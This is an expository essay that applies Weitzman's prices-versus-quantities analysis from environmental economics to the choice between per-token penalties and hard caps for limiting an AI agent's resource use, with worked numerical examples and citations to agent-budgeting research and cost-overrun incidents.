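# Prices versus Quantities: Environmental Economics as a Model for Limiting AI Resource Use

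## Charging an AI agent for resources or capping what it uses

Economists use "prices versus quantities" to describe the choice between two ways of limiting a harmful activity. A regulator can charge for each unit of the activity and let people decide how much is still worth doing, or it can fix the amount. In the textbook case of pollution, the charge is a tax on emissions and the fixed amount is a quota. An AI agent's operator, the person or organization that deploys it and sets its limits, faces the same choice. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal and uses up resources as it goes: tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), money, calls to outside tools, or computing power.

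An agent looking for a fault in a company's billing software uses tokens as it reads files, runs tests and reasons about the results. The operator can add a penalty to the agent's objective, which subtracts a charge for each unit of resource use from the agent's task score. The agent can still keep going, but it does best by stopping once the charge for further tokens exceeds what they add to the task score. Alternatively, the operator can set a cap, a fixed maximum that something outside the agent enforces. The run ends when usage reaches the cap, even if the agent hasn't found the fault.

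Researchers at Apple and Oxford have trained agents under both charges and caps. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared eleven training objectives, with budgets in tokens, tool calls or steps. One cuts every training run off at the budget and gives credit only for what the agent finished by then. Another lets the run continue and subtracts reward in proportion to resource use, starting with the first action. Several others subtract reward only for use beyond the budget.

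Commercial services mostly offer caps. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, distinguishes hard caps, which cut a service off and return errors, from soft caps, which send a warning email. A soft cap is not a cap in the sense used here, because a warning changes neither the agent's objective nor the amount it can use. Amazon and Google both introduced hard spending limits for their cloud services in the second half of 2026. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise $10,000 bill, even though they may not want their applications to fail when a budget runs out.

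### Marginal value and marginal harm

The marginal value of a resource is what one more unit adds to the worth of the task. It usually falls as use grows, since the agent tries the likeliest explanations of the fault first and spends later tokens on rarer ones. Suppose that after q thousand tokens the marginal value of another thousand, in cents, is

36 − 2(q − 32) + θ

The term θ stands for whatever makes one task more rewarding to work on than another. It is +10 or −10 with equal probability, but we set it to zero for now. At 32 thousand tokens, another thousand is worth 36 cents, and this value falls by 2 cents with each additional thousand, a rate called the slope of marginal value, b. At 50 thousand tokens, more tokens are worth nothing, so an agent with no limit would stop there.

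Marginal harm is the harm from using one more unit of a resource, and its slope d is how fast that harm rises with use. The agent needs a limit because its objective leaves this harm out. Economists call such an effect an externality, which Hsu's *Prices versus quantities* defines as an effect that falls on someone other than the decision-maker and that the decision-maker does not consider. If an agent's objective counts only the finished task, even its operator's token bill is an externality.

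The simplest harm is waste. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of Maxio, caught an agent that wasted $1,000 of tokens in one weekend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). A costlier case made the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives the details secondhand. A financial-services company had set an agent to reconcile its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool for formatting the record failed. Without any attacker involved, the agent tried again and again to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour.

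Resource use can also crowd out other users. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Google reportedly restricted Meta's access to its Gemini models when capacity ran short, which delayed some projects (Curry, 2026, *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*). According to the podcast SuperDataScience, Anthropic introduced weekly limits because a small fraction of its customers ran Claude around the clock, which left less capacity for everyone else. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic later told subscribers their sessions would run through usage limits faster at peak hours. This was in effect a peak-hour price increase, because each token used up more of a subscriber's allowance when it did the most harm to others.

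An agent's resource use can also have wider side effects. The ledger agent disrupted live business transactions as well as running up a bill. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes companies letting agents call other software and adjust systems in production. In such a setting, an unnecessary tool call may be worse than an unnecessary token, which costs a little money, because the call may change something that other people rely on.

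If marginal harm is 4 + q cents per thousand tokens, so that d is 1, it equals marginal value at 32 thousand tokens, where both are 36 cents. An agent that uses 50 thousand tokens produces $25.00 of value and $14.50 of harm, a net benefit of $10.50. Stopping at 32 thousand reduces value to $21.76 and harm to $6.40, which raises the net benefit to $15.36.

### From polluting firms to agents

In this comparison the operator has the regulator's role and the agent has the firm's.

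| Pollution control | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Operator |
| Polluting firm | Agent |
| Emissions | Resource use (q) |
| Pollution tax | Penalty |
| Pollution quota | Cap |
| Abatement: emissions the firm avoids | Units the agent forgoes |
| Abatement cost | Task value lost |

In the example, abatement is the cut of 18 thousand tokens, from 50 thousand to 32 thousand, and its cost is the $3.24 of value that the agent no longer produces. The marginal abatement cost curve is the marginal value curve read backward from 50 thousand tokens. Giving up the 18th thousand costs about 36 cents, the value those tokens would have produced.

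A. C. Pigou proposed in 1920 to tax pollution according to its marginal harm, and John Dales proposed in 1968 to issue a limited number of tradable pollution permits. Carbon taxes and carbon markets now apply these ideas on a large scale. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that when the regulator is unsure of the costs and benefits, which kind of control does better depends on the relative slopes of the marginal cost and marginal benefit curves.

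Weitzman's model treats the regulated quantity as something desirable, such as clean air rather than smoke, so for an AI agent the "cost" is the lost task value and the "benefit" is the harm avoided. The rest of the model carries over easily because Weitzman wrote it for any large organization that needs to control one activity within it. Treating an agent as a firm also has precedents. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a single agent a production function, like a factory's, and has it choose its inputs to minimize cost. It sets a token's price as the purchase price plus a charge for the delay the token causes.

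Weitzman remarks in passing that private companies almost never manage their own divisions by setting prices, and that Ford and General Motors tried such schemes and dropped them. This counts slightly against penalties, because an operator and its agent also belong to one organization. Weitzman did not think the remark settled anything, since companies may exist precisely to handle what prices handle badly.

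### Why the two limits are equivalent under full knowledge

If the operator knows both curves, it makes no difference which limit it picks. Suppose V(q) is the total value of the task after q units and H(q) is the total harm. The operator wants the q that maximizes V(q) − H(q). At that point, q\*, marginal value equals marginal harm, and p\* is their common level.

Under a cap at q\*, the agent maximizes V(q) subject to q ≤ q\*. The usual approach is to attach a multiplier λ to the limit and maximize V(q) − λ(q − q\*), which requires marginal value to equal λ. More use would still add value at q\*, so the agent uses the full q\*, and λ equals p\*. This multiplier is the shadow price of the cap, which is the gain from loosening it by one unit.

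Under a penalty of p\*, the agent maximizes V(q) − p\*q, and it stops where marginal value equals p\*. That is q\* again.

With the numbers above, the cap is 32 thousand tokens and its shadow price is 36 cents per thousand. Raising the cap to 33 thousand would add 35 cents of value, and for smaller increases the gain per thousand approaches 36 cents. An agent with no cap but a penalty of 36 cents per thousand tokens also stops at 32 thousand. The penalty lowers its score by $11.52, but this is only an accounting difference, because the tokens used, the task value and the harm are the same as under the cap.

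A cap that the agent never reaches has a shadow price of zero, as *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) points out for token budgets. The agent here would stop at 50 thousand tokens anyway, so a cap of 60 thousand has no effect, just like a penalty of zero.

Full knowledge includes knowing θ. For a task with θ = +10, the best cap is about 35.3 thousand tokens and the matching penalty is about 39.3 cents. With θ = −10, they are 28.7 thousand tokens and 32.7 cents. The operator needs the same facts to find either the cap or the penalty. Weitzman used this point to argue against the common belief that prices are better because they require less information.

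The equivalence's only condition, which Weitzman put in a footnote, is that the curves have the usual convex shapes. For an agent, this means diminishing returns from the start. Reasoning models can violate this condition. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled a small mathematics model's solutions at many lengths and found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. Short attempts failed consistently, accuracy rose sharply past a threshold, and then the gains tapered off. They model the value of t tokens as zero up to a threshold τ and as α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)) beyond it.

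Suppose the threshold is 10 thousand tokens and value peaks at 30 thousand. The average value per token is then highest at 20 thousand. Any price low enough to make the task worth starting leads the agent to use at least 20 thousand tokens, and at any higher price it does best not to start. A cap can hold the agent to 15 thousand tokens, an amount it would not choose at any price.

A penalty can still bring average use to 15 thousand tokens per task. At the break-even price, the agent gains equally from a run of 20 thousand tokens and from no run at all, so it could take on three tasks in four. That mixture yields about 17 percent more value per task than stopping every run at 15 thousand. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves more generally that when a limit applies to expected use, the limited problem and its priced form have the same best value, even without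 convexity. For neural networks, the result holds approximately if the network is flexible enough. However, a price may still fail to lead the agent to the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that some constrained problems have a best policy that no weighted combination of rewards can induce. A limit on average use is also weaker than a cap. Every run in the example uses 20 thousand tokens, and the price alone does not determine how many runs the agent makes.

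### CLAUSE, a system with both controls

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds this relation between caps and prices into a working system. It answers questions from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, such as those between films and their actors. One agent assembles a small piece of the graph, a second follows paths through it, and a third selects the text that a language model reads before answering. The system counts edits to the graph, steps taken and tokens selected, and each has a budget and a multiplier.

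During training the agents maximize accuracy minus the sum of each multiplier times the matching resource use. The multipliers change as training goes on:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average use − budget))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The price of a step rises when the agents use more steps than budgeted and drifts down toward zero when they use fewer. Zhao and colleagues call the multipliers resource prices and show that, under standard regularity conditions, each one ends up equal to the accuracy gained from one more unit of its budget. After training, an operator can run the same system in cap mode, with three budgets, or in price mode, with three fixed prices.

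In one example, the system had to name the actors who appeared with Brian Backer in a film. It had a cap of 512 tokens but stopped after selecting two snippets totaling about 36 tokens, so a higher cap would not have helped on that question.

Adjusting the prices during training helped. The full system answered 87.3 percent of a set of questions about films correctly. With prices frozen, it answered 84.6 percent correctly and explored 15 percent more of the graph than the full system did. With no prices, it answered 85.0 percent correctly and explored 28 percent more. In a separate test with limits on graph size and delay, the feasibility rate was only 34 percent with prices and 12 percent without them. The training objective constrains only average use, so the system can still exceed its budget on a single question. An operator who needs a guarantee for each question has to use cap mode,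 which ends the attempt when a budget runs out.

A cap and a penalty match exactly only if the operator knows the curves before the run begins. Usually θ becomes known only once the agent is at work. If the operator has to set the limit beforehand, based on the average task, the best choice is a cap of 32 thousand tokens or a penalty of 36 cents. The agent then uses 32 thousand tokens under the cap whatever θ turns out to be, while under the penalty it uses 37 thousand on the more rewarding task and 27 thousand on the less rewarding one. The best amounts were 35.3 and 28.7 thousand, so both limits miss. The operator may be just as unsure about harm, such as how scarce capacity will be that afternoon or what a stray tool call might break. If a penalty and a cap differ only because of uncertainty, does it matter whether the operator is unsure about the value of the task or about the harm?

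## Weitzman's rule: compare the slopes of harm and value

If the operator is unsure only about harm, a penalty and a cap do equally well, provided that harm varies independently of the task's value. If the operator is unsure about value, one usually does better than the other, and which one depends on the slopes of marginal value and marginal harm. This is the main result of Weitzman's 1974 paper.

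As Weitzman later explained in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018), a price stabilizes marginal cost and lets the quantity vary, whereas a fixed quantity lets marginal cost vary. Under the penalty of 36 cents per thousand tokens, the agent always stops when another thousand tokens are worth 36 cents. Under the cap of 32 thousand tokens, another thousand may be worth 46 cents or 26 cents when it stops.

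In theory the operator could set a different limit for every possible θ. Weitzman sets this aside because such a schedule would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and often only the producer knows θ. He instead compares the best single price with the best single quantity, each chosen in advance and left in place for a while.

### Deriving the rule

Let q̂ be the use at which expected marginal value equals expected marginal harm, let p̂ be their level there, and let x be the distance of actual use from q̂. Then

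marginal value = p̂ − bx + θ

marginal harm = p̂ + dx

Here θ has mean zero and variance σ². In the running example, q̂ is 32 thousand tokens, p̂ is 36 cents, b is 2 and σ² is 100.

Moving use from q̂ by x changes task value by (p̂ + θ)x − bx²/2 and harm by p̂x + dx²/2. The change in net benefit is therefore

θx − (b + d)x²/2

A binding cap makes x constant. The first term then averages to zero and the second can only make the result worse, so the best cap is q̂, where x is zero.

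Under a penalty p, the agent stops where marginal value equals p, which gives x = (p̂ − p + θ)/b. Use is now high on the tasks where θ is high, so θx averages σ²/b instead of zero. The average of x² is (p̂ − p)²/b² + σ²/b². The operator can remove the first part of this by setting p equal to p̂, which is the best penalty, and x becomes θ/b. Because the best cap leaves net benefit at its starting level, the penalty's expected change is also its advantage over the cap:

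Δ = σ²/b − (b + d)σ²/(2b²) = σ²(b − d)/(2b²)

The penalty is better when Δ is positive, which depends only on whether b is larger than d. The formula splits into a gain of σ²/(2b) and a loss of dσ²/(2b²). The gain is the extra task value from using more tokens on tasks where they are worth more and fewer on the others. The loss arises because marginal harm rises with use, so using 5,000 extra tokens on one run adds more harm than using 5,000 fewer on another run prevents.

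Weitzman's own version, his equation 20, is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

C″ is the slope of marginal cost and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. Here the cost is lost task value and the benefit is avoided harm, so as the agent forgoes more tokens, marginal cost rises at rate b and marginal benefit falls at rate d. Substituting b for C″ and −d for B″ gives the formula above. In *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, Adar and Griffin (1976) obtained the same expression for pollution taxes and standards, but with the opposite sign because they subtract the tax's gain from the standard's.

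### The standing example

Suppose marginal harm is 36 + d(q − 32) cents per thousand tokens, and d is 0.5. Marginal value equals marginal harm at 36 thousand tokens on a task with θ = +10, and at 28 thousand on a task with θ = −10. Under the penalty, the agent uses 37 thousand tokens on the first task and 27 thousand on the second, which is one thousand too many and one thousand too few. The gap between marginal value and marginal harm widens by b + d, or 2.5 cents, with each thousand tokens away from the optimum, so the loss on each task is a triangle with an area of 1.25 cents. The cap misses the optimum by 4 thousand tokens on each task and loses 20 cents. The difference between the two losses, Δ, is 18.75 cents per task.

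If d is 8, the best amounts are 33 and 31 thousand tokens. Under the penalty, the agent still uses 37 or 27 thousand, because its objective includes the charge but not the harm. Each miss of 4 thousand tokens now costs 80 cents. The cap misses by one thousand, which costs 5 cents, so Δ is −75 cents.

| Slope of marginal harm (d) | Best use, in thousands (θ = +10 / −10) | Expected loss under penalty (cents) | Expected loss under cap (cents) | Δ (cents) |
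|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 / 27 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 36 / 28 | 1.25 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 35.3 / 28.7 | 4.2 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 34.5 / 29.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 33 / 31 | 80 | 5 | −75 |

Ideally, the agent's penalty for each additional unit of a resource would equal the harm that unit causes. A fixed penalty per unit approximates this marginal harm curve with a horizontal line, and a cap approximates it with a vertical one. The penalty is therefore the better approximation when the curve is flat, and the cap is better when it is steep.

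The slope d depends largely on where the resource comes from. Weitzman notes that an organization's marginal benefit from a good is constant if it can buy or sell any amount of the good outside at a fixed price. An operator that rents computing power at a fixed price per token is in this position, at least with respect to its bill, so its d is zero and a penalty equal to the rental price produces the right use whatever θ is. An operator with its own nearly full machines has a much steeper curve, since every additional token delays someone else's work. Weitzman expects such curves to flatten over longer periods as more substitutes become available, which for the operator could mean buying more machines.

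A flat harm curve also reduces what the operator needs to know. The operator should set the penalty equal to the marginal harm, regardless of how the agent responds.

*Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes a gap between theory and practice in setting charges. In traditional theory, the size of the harm is enough to set the charge, while debates over congestion pricing have moved from the harm traffic does to how much a charge would reduce it. In Weitzman's model, how much users respond to a charge matters for setting it only if marginal harm changes with use.

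### Why independent uncertainty about harm drops out

If marginal harm is also uncertain, with a shock η that averages zero, the change in net benefit gains the term −ηx. The agent does not respond to η, so x is unrelated to η under either limit, and the term averages zero.

Adar and Griffin make the same point with a diagram in which only the damage is uncertain. The regulator knows exactly how firms will respond to a tax, so the tax and the standard produce the same pollution. If the damage turns out worse than expected, the loss is the same under both.

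Suppose η is +10 or −10 cents at even odds, independently of θ, and d is 0.5. This uncertainty about harm raises the expected loss by 20 cents under either limit, from 1.25 to 21.25 cents under the penalty and from 20 to 40 cents under the cap. The difference between the limits is still 18.75 cents, so the operator can choose between them, and set either one, using only the average marginal harm curve.

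This holds for an operator that cares only about averages, which Adar and Griffin call risk neutral. In the example, the penalty raises average harm per task only from $8.96 to $9.02, but it raises the largest possible harm from $12.16 to $14.52 because the agent may use 37 thousand tokens on a harmful run. An operator that gives extra weight to large harms could reasonably choose the cap despite a positive Δ. The result also requires independence, because −ηx no longer averages zero if the runs that gain most also do the most harm.

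Uncertainty about value changes the size of Δ but not its sign, because σ² multiplies the whole formula. If θ is ±20 instead of ±10, Δ rises from 18.75 to 75 cents when d is 0.5, and falls from −75 to −300 cents when d is 8. An operator that has little idea how many tokens a task should use can therefore lose more by choosing wrongly, but that uncertainty alone gives it no reason to prefer a penalty.

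### Flat value curves and uncertain slopes

Under a penalty, a shock of θ changes use by θ/b, so use swings more when the value curve is flatter. If b is 0.5 instead of 2, the same 10-cent shock, up or down, moves the agent's use to 52 or 12 thousand tokens. With d at 1, Δ falls from 12.5 to −100 cents. Errors in setting the penalty also have a larger effect, since a penalty one cent too low adds 2 thousand tokens when b is 0.5, compared with 500 when b is 2.

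An agent's value curve is likely to be flat when it works through many similar items, such as documents that are about equally likely to contain something useful. Weitzman discusses a related case, in which a producer has only a few techniques and marginal cost rises in steps. Suppose each file takes a thousand tokens to read, and an agent has 32 promising files worth 50 cents each and 40 less promising ones worth 30 cents each. If the penalty is 36 cents per thousand tokens, the agent reads only the 32 promising files. If every file turns out to be worth 10 cents more, it reads all 72.

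When the value curve is very steep, the two limits produce nearly the same use. For example, an agent that has to convert a fixed set of files gains little from tokens beyond what the job needs and loses a lot by stopping before it finishes. With b at 20 and d at 8, Δ is only 1.5 cents. Weitzman thinks other considerations should decide such cases, and he proposes Δ as a benchmark for weighing them. If a cap is easier to enforce, that advantage would need to be worth more than 1.5 cents per task to justify choosing the cap.

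The operator may also be unsure of b itself. In a footnote, Weitzman lets the response to a price vary around its average and finds, in the agent's terms,

Δ = σ²(b − d(1 + δ²))/(2b²)

Here 1/b is the average response of use to a one-cent change in the penalty, and δ² is the variance of the actual response when it is expressed as a multiple of that average. The average response in the standing example is 500 tokens. If the actual response is equally likely to be 250 or 750 tokens, δ² is 0.25, and Δ falls from −75 to −100 cents when d is 8. When d is 1.8, Δ falls from +2.5 to about −3.1 cents, so the better choice switches from the penalty to the cap. A more variable response spreads use more widely, and the additional harm grows with the square of the spread. Independent uncertainty about d has no such effect, because use doesn't depend on d once the operator has set either limit.

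### Can penalties go wrong more often than caps?

Weitzman suspected that prices could be a "disastrous" choice far more often than quantities, because of how Δ behaves at extreme slopes. Δ falls without limit if harm becomes very steep, or if value becomes very flat while harm does not. It rises without limit only if both become very flat and harm remains the flatter of the two. With b at 2 and σ at 10, the penalty can do better than the cap by at most 25 cents, but it can do worse by any amount. A planner who does not know the slopes may therefore prefer a quantity limit as the more conservative choice.

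Weitzman presents this argument as an impression, and it does not show how common the dangerous slopes are. For AI agents, conditions that strongly favor penalties may not be rare. An agent that reads similar documents on rented computing power has a flat value curve and an even flatter harm curve. With b at 0.5 and d at zero, the penalty's advantage is one dollar per task.

Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman (2015), in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice*, offer some support for Weitzman's suspicion. Using curved cost and benefit functions and a shock that multiplies marginal cost, they find that expected welfare under a quantity limit does not depend on the shock's variance, while under a price it depends on the shock's whole distribution. They suggest that a price might even produce net losses when the variance is large. But the more predictable instrument can still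 have the lower expected net benefit. In the standing example with d at 0.5, the cap's expected net benefit is $12.80 whatever σ is, and the penalty's is higher at every σ above zero.

### How far the straight lines can be trusted

The formula is exact if both curves are straight and θ moves the value curve up or down without tilting it. Where the curves are not straight, Weitzman assumed that uncertainty is small enough for straight lines to approximate marginal cost and benefit over the relevant range, and he cited work by Paul Samuelson to defend this. Malcomson (1978) challenged the method in *A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations*, and Weitzman (1978) replied in the same issue of the journal.

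The approximation is least reliable where the formula gives its largest numbers. When b is 0.5, use varies from 12 to 52 thousand tokens, so the lines have to fit over a range of 40 thousand. Even the standing example is slightly unrealistic when d is 8, because the harm line falls below zero under 27.5 thousand tokens, which would mean that using more tokens prevents harm. Setting marginal harm to zero there, with the same penalty and cap, changes Δ only from −75 to −74.5 cents.

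Shocks may also scale the value curve instead of shifting it. Adar and Griffin show that the best tax then changes and that the comparison depends on the distribution of the shock. They recommend trying several distributions to see whether the choice stays the same. Suppose tasks are worth 25 percent more or 25 percent less than average at every level of use. The best penalty falls from 36 cents to about 35.1 when d is 0.5, and to 32.5 when d is 8. Δ is then 15.8 cents in the first case and −58.6 cents in the second, while the simple formula gives 15.2 and −60.8. The formula therefore gives the right choice of limit in both cases and a close estimate of the advantage.

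Weitzman judged in 2018 that his insight about slopes by and large still held in extensions to curved functions. He was assessing his own result, but Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman also found him largely correct. For an agent whose value and harm functions are moderately curved, the rule is a reasonable first guide, though the exact Δ is less reliable.

### Caps that do not bind

Weitzman's quantity is an order to produce an exact amount, whereas an agent's cap is a maximum, so an agent that finishes early leaves part of it unused. This difference doesn't matter in the running example, because an agent with no limit would use 45 thousand tokens even on the less rewarding task. It would use less than the cap of 32 thousand only if θ were below −36.

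Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman (2004), in *Prices versus Quantities Reconsidered*, study regulations that set a maximum, like a speed limit that some drivers never approach. Their model has firms of low and high productivity. If the limit constrains every firm, they get Weitzman's formula. If productivity differs enough, the regulator can do better with a looser limit that constrains only the highly productive firms. They treat a mix of firms as formally equivalent to uncertainty about a single firm, so their result also applies to one agent that receives a mix of small and large tasks.

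Suppose that four tasks in five are small, with θ = −40, and one in five is large, with θ = +160, while b is 2 and d is 1. The slope rule favors the penalty by $8.00 per task over an order to use exactly 32 thousand tokens. But with no limit, the agent would stop at 30 thousand tokens on a small task, so the operator can set a cap for the large tasks alone, at 85.3 thousand tokens, which is exactly the right amount for them. The penalty would let the agent use 112 thousand tokens on a large task. The expected loss is $1.54 per task under the cap and $2.67 under the penalty, so the cap is better here even though value is twice as steep as harm.

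The cap is the better limit in this case, even though average use is about 41 thousand tokens under the cap and 32 thousand under the penalty. Brozović and colleagues find that caps have the greatest advantage when only a small proportion of firms are highly productive and firms differ greatly. Anthropic aimed its weekly limits at a similar pattern of use.

Limits on the possible range of use can also strengthen the case for a penalty. In *The Weitzman price corner*, Goodkind and Coggins (2015) consider industries that respond to a tax by cutting pollution completely or not at all. They find that when uncertainty about marginal cost is high, these corner outcomes give the tax an additional advantage, which can reverse a recommendation for a quantity limit.

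For an agent, the corners are not starting a task and finishing all of it. Suppose a batch of documents can absorb at most 64 thousand tokens, b is 0.25, d is 1 and θ is ±30. According to the formula, a penalty of 36 cents would move use by 120 thousand tokens in either direction, and the cap would be better by $54 per task. But the most the agent can do in response to the penalty is skip the batch or read all of it. The best amounts are 8 and 56 thousand tokens, so the penalty misses by 8 thousand, while a cap of 32 thousand misses by 24 thousand. The penalty is therefore better by $3.20 per task.

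## When the runs that gain most also do most harm

Uncertainty about harm affects the choice between a penalty and a cap unless harm varies independently of the task's value, and the two may well be correlated. When a company's payment system fails, a repair is worth a great deal, and a careless tool call can do more damage than usual. If the most valuable runs also do the most harm per token, a penalty performs worse than Weitzman's rule predicts, because it lets the agent use extra tokens on those runs. The penalty performs better than predicted if the most valuable runs do the least harm per token.

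### The covariance term

Suppose an unknown amount η shifts the marginal harm curve up or down, as θ does the marginal value curve, and η also averages zero. Moving use by x from q̂ then changes net benefit by

(θ − η)x − (b + d)x²/2

A cap fixes x, so the first term still averages zero and the best cap stays where it was. The best penalty doesn't change either, and under it the agent sets x to θ/b. The harm shock therefore costs ηθ/b on a given run and cov/b on average, where cov is the covariance of θ and η. Because both shocks average zero, their covariance is simply the average of their product. The penalty's advantage becomes

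Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²) − cov/b

Weitzman gave this correction in a footnote and explained it using the example of a firm that produces something beneficial. Under a fixed price, the firm produces less when its marginal cost is high. If marginal benefit tends to be high at the same time, the firm cuts back when its output is most useful. A fixed quantity would prevent that cutback.

In the standing example with d at 0.5, the penalty is better by 18.75 cents per task if harm is independent of value. If marginal harm is instead 6 cents higher on tasks with θ = +10 and 6 cents lower on tasks with θ = −10, the covariance is 60, the correction is 30 cents, and Δ falls to −11.25 cents. The best amounts are now 33.6 and 30.4 thousand tokens instead of 36 and 28, because extra harm offsets most of a rewarding task's extra value. Under the penalty, the agent still uses 37 or 27 thousand tokens.

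If harm moves by 6 cents in the opposite direction, the best amounts move apart to 38.4 and 25.6 thousand tokens. The cap is then off from the best amount by 6.4 thousand tokens on every task and the penalty by only 1.4 thousand, so Δ rises to 48.75 cents.

| Change in marginal harm when value rises by 10 cents | Covariance | Best use, in thousands (θ = +10 / −10) | Expected loss under penalty (cents) | Expected loss under cap (cents) | Δ (cents) |
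|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 60 | 33.6 / 30.4 | 14.45 | 3.2 | −11.25 |
| +3.75 | 37.5 | 34.5 / 29.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 36 / 28 | 1.25 | 20 | 18.75 |
| −2.5 | −25 | 37 / 27 | 0 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| −6 | −60 | 38.4 / 25.6 | 2.45 | 51.2 | 48.75 |

When harm falls by 2.5 cents as value rises by 10, the penalty produces the best amount on every task, even though the harm curve slopes upward. The agent's extra 5 thousand tokens raise marginal harm by 2.5 cents, which cancels the fall. A flat harm curve no longer guarantees that a penalty is better. When d is zero and harm moves by 6 cents in the same direction as value, the cap is better by 5 cents. Stranlund (2015) states the general result in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, which is that constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be optimal under correlated uncertainty.

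### How much correlation it takes

For two decades after Weitzman's paper, environmental economists generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice between prices and quantities. Robert Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that this could lead them to recommend the wrong one. He found that, under plausible parameter values, taking this uncertainty into account can change the recommendation from a price to a quantity. He thought the opposite change was less likely.

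The formula itself is lopsided in this way. In the standing example, the penalty's advantage without correlation is at most 25 cents, so a covariance above 50 makes the cap better however flat the harm curve is. No negative covariance, however large, makes the penalty better at every slope. A covariance of −60 makes the penalty better by 5 cents when d is 4, but the cap is still better when d is 8.

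Even a weak correlation can matter if harm is very uncertain, because the covariance is the correlation times the standard deviations of the two shocks. With d at 0.5, the two limits tie at a covariance of 37.5. This requires a correlation of 0.63 if the standard deviation of harm is 6 cents, but only 0.09 if it is 40 cents. The second case is probably more typical of pollution, since Stavins thought that the benefits of control are usually much more uncertain than the costs.

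Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, gives examples of positive and negative relations between the costs and benefits of pollution control. A worldwide rise in demand can make control both more expensive, because firms have to cut emissions while producing more, and more beneficial, because other industries are polluting more. The relation can be negative if a limited research effort goes either into cheaper abatement, which lowers the cost of control, or into capturing pollution afterward, which lowers the benefit of control.

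In climate policy, the costs and benefits of cutting emissions may be positively correlated, a possibility economists overlooked for some time. Stavins (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy*, describes a 2018 analysis by Karp and Traeger in which a technological advance makes cutting emissions cheaper both now and later. Future governments respond by cutting more, so less carbon dioxide accumulates and a ton emitted today does less damage. The benefit of cutting emissions today therefore falls along with the cost. In many of their calibrated cases, a quantity limit does better than a tax, although economists had thought that climate change clearly favored a tax. Stavins concludes that the choice depends on how large the effect of this correlation is compared with the effect of the slopes.

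### Charges that rise with use

An operator could also let the charge per token rise with use. If harm is independent of value, the best such charge follows the expected marginal harm curve, and the agent then uses the amount that is best in expectation for every θ. Shrestha (2001), in *The choice of environmental policy instruments under correlated uncertainty*, examines how correlation affects the case for such a nonlinear tax.

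In the running example with a covariance of 60, a charge of 36 cents that rises by 0.5 cents per thousand tokens leads the agent to use 36 or 28 thousand tokens. The expected loss is 7.2 cents, compared with 14.45 under the fixed penalty and 3.2 under the cap. For the agent to use the best amounts, 33.6 and 30.4 thousand, the charge would have to rise by 4.25 cents per thousand tokens. The operator needs to know the covariance to calculate that rate.

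### Kang's worst-case result

Kang asks what a regulator should do without this knowledge. In the model, the regulator knows the distribution of consumers' demand and the average harm per unit, but not how the two are related. It may use any price schedule, including a cap, which is equivalent to an infinite price above some amount. Kang judges each schedule by its result under the least favorable relation between demand and harm.

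No schedule based on use alone can separate harmful consumers from harmless ones. The harm falls on others, so two consumers with the same demand choose the same amount, however much harm each does. Under any schedule, consumers with stronger demand use at least as much as those with weaker demand. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the largest users, and total harm is the average harm per unit times the largest amount anyone uses. Only lowering that maximum reduces this worst-case harm. Charging smaller users would reduce the value they get without reducing it, so the best policy is a ceiling with no charge below it. Limits on monthly purchases of guns or the decongestant pseudoephedrine have this form.

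The best policy can change if the regulator knows whether consumers with stronger demand tend to do more or less harm per unit. If they tend to do less, a uniform tax on a harmful good is best. The worst remaining possibility is then that harm and demand are unrelated, so the regulator can treat every unit as doing average harm and set the tax equal to that average. Kang points out that this tax requires no knowledge of demand. If consumers with stronger demand tend to do more harm per unit, the ceiling remains best. For a beneficial good the direction is reversed, so a uniform subsidy for vaccines is best if the people keenest to get them also protect others the most.

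The consumers in this model can stand for separate runs of one agent. Suppose marginal harm averages 36 cents per thousand tokens and doesn't change with use, and the operator knows nothing about how harm relates to value. In the worst case, marginal harm is 72 cents on the rewarding tasks and zero on the others. The cap of 32 thousand tokens is then better than the 36-cent penalty by $1.55 per task. If all the harm falls on the less rewarding tasks, the penalty is better by $2.05. Every run uses the same amount under the cap, so average harm is the same in both cases, which gives the cap the better worst case.

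An operator that thought the two extremes equally likely would still choose the penalty, which is better by 25 cents on average. The case for the ceiling therefore depends on wanting a guarantee. Kang says this explicitly when applying the argument to Weitzman's own setting. The best policy there is again a fixed quantity, even though Kang assumes that the marginal benefit of pollution control is constant, which under Weitzman's rule always favors a price.

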